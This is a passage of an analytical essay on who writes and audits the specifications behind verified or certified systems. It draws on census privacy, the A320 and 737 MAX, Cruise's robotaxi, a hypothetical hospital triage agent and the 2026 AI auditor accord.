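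The comments mostly came from people who work with census data and benefit from more accuracy. The woman whose ethnicity a snoop wants to learn benefits from privacy, but she is unlikely to have read about ε, let alone written to the Bureau about it. A panel of ordinary respondents might have chosen a lower ε, which gives more privacy but larger errors. Some of the same people would then have lost money or representation because of those errors, so the conflict would have remained. Asking them would still have been worthwhile, but they probably would not have found an answer that nobody contested.

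In 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, took over writing the specification. Its 4 June order declared that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies". Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research and Federal* (2026) notes that the order took effect immediately, without public comment. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), the Bureau can now either publish coarser figures, for example by merging small areas, or withhold figures.

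The order rules out a guarantee of differential privacy for any useful table, whatever ε the Bureau chooses. Without randomness, the same records always produce the same figures. If changing one person's answers changes any published figure, the original result has probability 1 with the old records and 0 with the new ones. The definition then requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0, which is false for every ε. A table published this way may still be hard to attack, but Johnson and Bowen warn in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves protection back towards the standards of 1980, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

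People who use the data may not gain either. A village that objected to a noisy population figure may end up with no separate figure. The Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), issued with four other organisations, predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. Quinterno's *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (2026) reports that the Bureau has already delayed the 2025 results of its main annual survey indefinitely.

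### The A320 that had not landed

In 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw. As far as the public record shows, nobody had formally proved its braking logic, but the manufacturer had written requirements, aviation authorities had certified the aircraft, and the logic worked as specified.

The aircraft's logic used weight as well as wheel speed, though Easterbrook's account of the accident mentions only sensors on the wheels. The spoilers, panels on the wings that press the aircraft onto the runway, could rise only if each main landing-gear leg carried at least about 6.3 tonnes or the wheels were turning at 72 knots or more. Reverse thrust required that weight on both legs. Strict conditions made sense because these devices can be deadly in the air. In 1991 a thrust reverser opened in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, killing all 223 people on board.

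At Warsaw the pilots expected a crosswind and, following the usual technique, landed with one wing low. The right wheels touched down about nine seconds before the left ones, so until then only one landing gear leg carried weight. The right wheels slid over the water on the runway without spinning fast enough. By the time the left wheels came down and the logic released the spoilers and reversers, too little runway remained to stop.

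The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the main cause and the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. The pilots had added speed because of a reported wind shear, and by the time they landed the wind was behind them. A different rule or a different landing approach might have prevented the accident.

A pilot writing the rule might still have missed the problem. Every airline pilot knows that a crosswind landing can put one leg down first, and Airbus's own test pilots knew it too. The other leg usually follows within a second or two, and the wheels usually spin up. Neither condition was met this time because the second leg came down late and the runway was very wet, a combination few people would have thought of unprompted. Someone who systematically searched for cases where the aircraft was on the ground and neither condition held might have found it. Later A320s have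 a less strict rule, under which the spoilers rise part of the way when one leg is compressed and the pilot has selected reverse thrust, which helps to push the other leg down.

### Four seconds in the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and in response, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was a conventional program with no formal proof. Boeing had written the requirements for MCAS and most of its safety analysis, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had certified that the aircraft complied with its rules.

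The analysis assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, the pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. MCAS moved the horizontal tail by 0.27 degrees per second, up to a limit of about 2.5 degrees. A pilot would have to undo 1.1 degrees of movement after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten. MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it.

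The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement alone. Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that caused this movement and also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The test was too narrow because it left out these distractions, which the crew would face during the four seconds.

In this case, the complaint that someone else should have had a say is much more than hindsight. Airline pilots did not know about MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. According to a congressional investigation, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond in 2012 and described the outcome as catastrophic. So someone at Boeing already knew the assumption could fail. Boeing also had a commercial reason not to draw attention to MCAS, because airlines wanted to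 avoid expensive simulator training. Having a more knowledgeable person write the specification would have made little difference unless that person also had the power to change the design.

The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots now train in a simulator for its failure. These changes make the aircraft depend much less on pilots reacting within four seconds.

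### The car that pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had permits from two California agencies and had tested its cars extensively, but nobody had proved anything about how they would behave after a collision. The company's software followed a rule that one could simplify as:

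- G (minor_collision → F pulled_over)

After a minor collision, the car eventually pulls over. Engineers from Exponent, a firm Cruise's lawyers hired to investigate, found that the car had misclassified the impact as a side collision, for which pulling over was the correct response. The car had lost track of the woman, although her legs were in view of one of its cameras.

Whether the car met its specification depends on where one draws the boundary. The part that planned its movements did what the rule required, given what the rest of the software reported. A formal proof about that part would have remained valid while the car was dragging her. The car as a whole did not respond correctly to the collision that had actually happened. A safer rule wouldn't have relied on the car knowing what it had hit:

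- G (collision ∧ ¬all_people_located → ¬move)

A paramedic would probably have suggested something similar, and so might any driver who has felt a bump and got out to look. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on. But the fire department had spent months complaining that stationary Cruise cars blocked its engines. If consulted in the summer of 2023, it might well have asked for cars that pull over more readily. Consulting only the fire department could have made this accident more likely, unless someone also asked what the car should do when a person disappears from view.

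Cruise changed the software on 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a collision. California had already suspended its permits, partly because officials said the company had not properly disclosed the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

### No verified AI system so far

There seems to be no documented case of a formally verified AI system that failed its users in deployment. The school and census algorithms had proofs but didn't use machine learning. Amsterdam's Smart Check used machine learning but was checked only with statistical tests, and the known faults in lean-zip and libcrux are in conventional software.

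This is weak evidence that verified AI is safe, since hardly any such systems are in use. The neural networks that researchers verify most often, such as those for ACAS Xu, are mainly benchmarks. Failures might also go unnoticed. Robertson and colleagues could compare San Francisco's promises with its results partly because a journalist had used a public records request to get the records of 4,594 kindergarten applications. If a company's customer-service agent provably follows an unfair refund policy, each customer sees only her own refusal, and the company has no duty to publish its records.

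## Judging a claim that a system has been verified

Buyers and officials seldom see a proof. They get a certificate with a headline claim and perhaps a technical appendix. The claim can be much broader than the theorem, and eight questions help to find the difference. Questions about the theorem come first, because readers need to know what property was proved before they ask who chose it.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
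|---|---|---|
| What exactly does the theorem guarantee? | The formula, the same rule in English, and some cases it allows and forbids | "The system is safe" |
| Which version does it cover? | An identifier for the exact build, which the buyer can compare with the one on offer | The product's name |
| What does the proof assume? | A list of axioms and domain assumptions, with the evidence for each | "Normal operating conditions" |
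| Which parts have no proof? | A list of them, with the tests the developers ran instead | A diagram with the whole product in one green box |
| Who wrote the specification, and who paid them? | Names, employers, and who had the last word | "Leading experts" |
| Whom did they consult, and who objected? | Each group, what it wanted, and why the authors overruled it if they did | "There were no objections" |
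| Who checked that the formula matches the intention? | People who know the work, judging cases that the formula's author didn't pick | "The proof checker accepted it" |
| Who can reopen the specification, and what triggers that? | A named body outside the company, and events such as an injury or a false assumption | "We review it regularly" |

A bad answer may still be honest. Someone in marketing may have written the certificate, so it helps to ask an engineer the same question. "There were no objections" may also be true, but if a rule makes some people wait so that others don't have to, probably nobody asked the people who wait.

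Good answers need checking too. Cryspen's documentation, for instance, lists which parts of libcrux are verified, but Symbolic Software reported that the build accepted one of those proofs without checking it. An auditor with technical help should ask to see every proof run from scratch, with no exemptions in the build settings.

### A certificate for a triage agent

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an agent for its emergency department. Arriving patients answer a language model's questions on a tablet, and a nurse measures their blood pressure and clips an oxygen sensor to a finger. The agent then puts each patient in a category from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). Suppose also that the agent comes with a certificate headlined "Formally verified safe: never leaves a critically ill patient waiting".

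According to the appendix, a small program sits between the language model and the waiting list and can override the model's category. The seller proved that this program obeys one rule:

- G (oxygen < 90 ∨ pressure < 90 → category ≤ 2)

If a patient's record contains an oxygen saturation below 90% or a systolic blood pressure below 90, the patient goes into category 1 or 2. The rule is sensible, and the proof is valid.

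The headline is about how long patients wait, but the theorem covers only which category they are put in. A patient in category 2 can still wait two hours if every doctor is busy. A program that put everyone in category 1 would also obey the rule, but it would make the waiting list useless. The rule also uses only two numbers. A woman having a stroke may have normal oxygen and high blood pressure, so only the language model's judgement, about which nobody has proved anything, can move her up the list.

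The proof covers version 3.2, but the hospital would be installing version 3.4. The seller's engineers say that hardly anything has changed, in which case they should be able to rerun the proof on version 3.4 with little trouble.

The appendix lists one assumption, that the readings are accurate. Fingertip sensors tend to read too high on dark skin, so a patient whose true saturation is 88% may be recorded at 91%, in which case the rule won't apply. The proof also relies on an unlisted assumption that a reading exists. If the sensor slips off and the field stays blank, the software treats "oxygen < 90" as false. The rule was also evidently written for adults. A healthy baby can have a systolic pressure below 90, so the rule could send a baby with a mild rash to the front of the queue.

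The parts without a proof include the language model, its questions, their translation for patients who don't speak English, and the screen where staff see the list. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives a formal guarantee about everything an AI agent does during a task, which was reason enough to doubt the headline. The checks that run while an agent works cover single steps or short sequences.

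The seller's engineers wrote the specification with two emergency doctors, whom the seller paid. They consulted no triage nurses or patients. The certificate lists no objections, but one of the doctors tells the auditor by phone that she wanted a blank reading to count as a low one, and that the seller refused because this would have put too many people in category 2. She may have been wrong, since people with loose sensors could then delay people who are really ill. But the hospital should have heard about the disagreement before it bought the product.

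The engineer who wrote the formula was the only person who checked it. A triage nurse who judged a dozen cases might well have asked what happens when the sensor falls off. Only the seller can reopen the specification, and it may do so "as appropriate". The hospital could ask for the contract to include definite triggers for reopening it, such as a new version, a different make of sensor, or any patient who collapses in the waiting room after the agent has put them in category 3, 4 or 5.

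A headline that claims only what the seller showed would be:

- In version 3.2, if a patient's record contains an oxygen reading below 90% or a systolic pressure below 90, the override program assigns category 1 or 2. The proof does not cover later versions, the language model, missing or wrong readings, or how long anyone waits.

This claim is much less effective as advertising, but it is more useful to the hospital because the nurses now know that they have to look for blank readings themselves and that the guarantee won't help a patient whose illness doesn't affect those two numbers.

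### Separating the author, the prover and the auditor

The seller in this example wrote the specification, proved the theorem and issued the certificate. A company in that position can drop whatever is hard to prove, and it has a commercial reason to do so. An auditor who helped to write the specification would be marking their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the same concern about firms that assess safety controls they helped to design, and adds that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a general endorsement. (Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so stricter rules for assessors could be good for business.)

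Of the three jobs, proving is the one that least needs to be independent of the seller, because a proof is valid whoever wrote it and anyone can run the checker again. If money is short, it is better spent on an independent specification author and an independent auditor.

Separate organisations can still make the same mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes how IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial. Two firms can be independent in all three ways and still use the same AI model, in which case they may share its blind spots. Ghanem's model applies to any pair of people or programs in which one makes something and the other checks it. Let b be the chance that an author gets a particular clause wrong, and t the chance that the checker would miss the error. Averaged over all clauses, the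 share with an undetected error is

E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

E stands for the average. The covariance, Cov, is positive if clauses that are hard for the author are also hard for the checker.

Suppose a specification has 1,000 clauses, and 900 of them are so easy that nobody gets them wrong. On the other 100, the author is wrong half the time and the checker misses half of the errors. Averaged over all 1,000 clauses, the author and the checker each have a failure rate of 5%. If their failures were unrelated, 2 or 3 errors would go undetected (5% of 5% of 1,000). Instead, about 25 would, because all the failures are in the same 100 clauses.

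People also share blind spots. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently from one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Two experiments with AI coding agents in 2026 also found many shared failures. Ghanem hypothesizes that AI models that build, defend and attack the same software all fail together, but nobody has yet measured this. One remedy is to use a different kind of check, such as a proof checker, which doesn't share a language model's blind spots, at least for the errors that the proof covers. A human reviewer helps more if they form an opinion before they read the model's verdict.

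Separation is expensive because a second team has to learn how the system works, and the people who know most about its sensors usually work for the seller. It also slows corrections. A proof attempt often fails because the specification is wrong, and a prover who can't change the specification has to wait for someone who can. The liblzma project avoided long waits because people approved revisions during the work. Desai warns that costly assessments could shut out smaller developers. For a free compression library, letting one team do everything and publish the theorem may be reasonable. For a triage agent, the hospital should insist on separate decisions, but the people making them should still talk every week.

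Even a perfect separation won't expose an error in the requirement if everybody works from that requirement. Suppose the hospital wants the agent to always put the sickest patients first. On a busy night, sicker people keep arriving, and a man with a painful but harmless kidney stone waits for 14 hours. A tester, a prover and an independent auditor will all find that the waiting list meets the requirement. Any check of a finished system needs a standard for what counts as correct, and a standard taken from the requirement contains the same mistake. Ghanem makes this point about specifications and concludes that authority over them has to stay with people. The man could point out the mistake because he is comparing the result with what he needs, and a nurse could have done so before anyone wrote the code.

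### Scoring who took part

Researchers have begun to assess whether developers asked people like him. Evaluations of AI often concentrate on technical staff, according to Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, who propose a broader procedure for outside assessors. The assessor interviews six groups, including leaders, developers, users and people the system affects, and collects material such as data and code. The assessor then scores a long list of topics from 1 to 4, once for how the team worked and once for the result. One of the topics is stakeholder engagement. These are the scores for how a team handled it while deciding what the system was for:

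| Score | What the team did |
|---|---|
| 1, lagging | Engaged none of the relevant groups |
| 2, basic | Engaged some of them and used some of their feedback |
| 3, intermediate | Engaged most of them, used most of their "useful and valid" input, and gave most of them a way to comment later |
| 4, industry-leading | Engaged representatives of every group, in the role the procedure gives them, and gave all of them an easy way to comment later |

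A buyer could learn a lot from such a score, but it has two weaknesses. First, someone has to decide which input is "useful and valid". The Participation Council's main advice to Amsterdam about Smart Check was to stop, and officials who wanted to continue could have called that advice neither useful nor valid. Second, the scores for results penalize teams that find disagreement. For a 4, the published text requires that all the input "has not been incorporated", which must be a slip. But even without the "not", no team could get a 4 if the people it consulted disagreed, because it couldn't incorporate conflicting requests. The care home can't make its robot wait both 15 seconds and 60. A team that talked only to people who agreed with each other would score higher than one that discovered a real dispute. It would be better to score whether the team recorded the objections and gave reasons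 for its decision.

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems, interviewing 11 people who had worked on them or used them. One was a large company's tool for tagging business documents. An interviewee said the company built it out of eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI. The team hadn't properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The company never put the tool into use. The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. A staff member who was meant to use it wanted to know how it affected people afterwards but had no way to find out. No proof about either program would have revealed these problems. Kim and colleagues conclude that if assessors can come only once, they should come early, while the team is still deciding what to build.

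This is early evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. None of the 11 people came from the communities the systems affect, and the housing staff member doubted that people who need housing would understand the interview questions. The researchers also didn't collect the systems' data or performance figures, so they hardly tested the scores for results. They then showed the procedure to six experts, most of whom found it comprehensive. One, a lawyer at a car company, couldn't "fathom" any employer of theirs submitting to an outside assessment. Some of the study's funding came from PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance.

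### The outside auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to outside assessment, although they will choose the assessors. They signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

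The companies apparently set the criteria themselves. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) describes the accord as having them put their own safety controls in place and then submit them to review. The minimum standards are internal too, whereas a committee outside any one company drafts the EU's harmonised standards. An auditor who starts work on 31 December may have nothing definite to audit against for a month. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

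The wording also leaves a lot open. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement in which one aim of the controls is that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Somebody has to decide what counts as unexpected. If the company decides, a model could do something that would alarm the owner of the system it enters, and the company could say it had expected this. The accord does not require a formal proof, but an official can still ask who wrote that clause, who objected to it and who can reopen it.

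The same questions apply to the safety cases that OpenAI has introduced for its models, because everything in such an argument depends on its top claim. If that claim is that a model doesn't help people make biological weapons, an auditor could confirm all the evidence for it without asking about fraud, or about teenagers who talk to the model all night. Before relying on a safety case, an official should find out who chose the top claim and whether anyone outside the company could have rejected it.
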